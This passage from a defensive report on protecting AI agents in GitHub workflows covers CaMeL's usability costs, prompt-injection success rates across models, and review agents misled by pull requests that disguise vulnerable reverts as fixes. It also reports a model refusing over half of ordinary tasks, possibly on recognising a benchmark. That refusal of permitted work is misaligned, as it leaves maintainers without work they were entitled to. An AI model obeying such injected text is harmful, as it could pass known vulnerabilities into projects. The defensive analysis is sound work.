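CaMeL makes agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to document the output format of every tool, because the planner writes code to handle results it hasn't seen.

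Those tests ran without policies, which reduce task completion further. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL with policies switched on completed 18 of 48 tasks with each of two models, about half as many as the paper's own design. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks got past CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. Both papers propose alternatives to CaMeL, and the SecureClaw comparison used an adapted version of it, so the results may somewhat understate its performance. Still, both indicate that strict policies prevent a good deal of legitimate work.

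How much an open-source project loses by fixing an agent's plan in advance depends on the agent's job. A triage agent needs a short, fixed plan, so it would lose almost nothing. A coding agent chooses its next step based on the last error message, so a planner can't write that step before the error appears.

### How far models resist on their own

Given these drawbacks, a maintainer might prefer to choose a resistant model and skip the restrictions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported in March on a large public competition that tested model resistance. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. To succeed in most scenarios, an attempt had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply.

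Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding scenarios, some of which imitated pull request reviews, averaged 2.51%. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants saw the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Attackers on GitHub know less, but a public project's workflow files still show them the agent's prompt and tools.

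A low success rate per attempt doesn't protect a project that lets people keep trying. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign of levelling off. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and skilled attackers do better than the average contestant. The 44 attacks in the researchers' benchmark that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, so an attack that works on the strongest model is likely to work on others.

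Models have improved since. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, four of the five newer models complied with none of the real attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 in the October tests. But these attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model may still work. They also found that Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it recognised a prompt-injection benchmark, so its 1.5% result is hard to interpret.

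A resistant model is worth choosing because it stops most attackers without restricting the agent's permissions, but it can't replace limits on what the agent can do. OpenAI advises companies that their controls "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned".

### What an agent without permissions can still spoil

An agent that can only write reviews can still be steered into writing bad ones, as GitInject showed. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) studied pull requests that undo an earlier security fix but describe the change as a security improvement or an urgent repair. This framing got known vulnerabilities past automated reviewers without giving the agent any commands. A project could have its security reviewer read the diff without the title, description or commit messages. The reviewer would then know less about what the author intended, and comments in the code could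 still mislead it.

Other programs can also act on an agent's output. GitHub doesn't start new workflows for events that the `github-actions` account causes, which prevents the simplest chains of one workflow triggering another. But if a nightly job hands every issue labelled "bug" to a coding agent, a stranger can influence what that agent works on by influencing the label.

An attacker can use the safeguards to stop work. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the whole run fails if the detection job finds a threat or breaks down. The example triage workflow handles all unlabelled issues in one run, so a single issue that reliably sets off the detector could leave them all unlabelled and would turn up again in the next run. Handling one issue per run would keep that issue from blocking the others.

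Strangers can also run up a project's costs. GitHub's *Cost Management* explains that each run uses workflow minutes and incurs the model vendor's charges. Keeping the key away from the agent doesn't help, because the project is still charged for requests sent through the proxy. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a cap on runs per user, which a project has to switch on. GitHub's example allows five runs an hour. At $1.11 a run, the cost Isbarov and colleagues measured for their spending attack, one account could still cost a project about $133 a day, and an attacker may have several accounts. GitHub also has a daily spending limit that stops agents from starting once it is reached. This protects the maintainers' money, but an attacker who uses up the allowance early in the day can stop triage until the next day. Requiring approval before each run prevents the spending, but a person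 then has to read every issue first.

### Verdicts that open gates

Projects with a growing queue may want to merge pull requests automatically when a review agent approves them. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026) tests this arrangement with 1,062 pull requests that reintroduce published vulnerabilities. The attacker writes both the code and the accompanying text that the model judges, and may invent test results or claim that the team has already agreed. The attacker can also submit again after a refusal.

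A review can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes a review that rightly blocked a pull request but missed the real problem, an authorisation flaw, and reported a different one. The contributor could fix the reported problem and leave the flaw in place, and the next review would then raise no objection.

It is much safer to let a model's verdict block an action than approve one. GitHub's threat detection uses its verdict to block an agent's requests. By default it runs on the same AI engine as the agent it checks, so text that fools one may well fool the other. Even then, the requests it lets through still have to fit the workflow's limits. GitHub is cautious about merging too, and says that projects can't yet use the findings of its AI security scan to enforce merge requirements. The scan also doesn't run on pull requests from forks.

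Ruth and Tomasz could follow the same rule. If the review agent finds a problem, the pull request waits until one of them has looked at it. If the agent finds none, its approval triggers nothing automatically. Ruth or Tomasz must still approve that exact commit before the change is merged, its text is labelled safe for agents, or its tests run on a machine with keys.

People are also poor gatekeepers. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, and a good model might have refused more often. This is a reason to require approval from both the model and a person, which is stricter than relying on either alone as long as the person is just as careful after the model approves. Since Ruth tends to relax after a clean report, she could read the diff before opening the agent's review, which takes no extra time.
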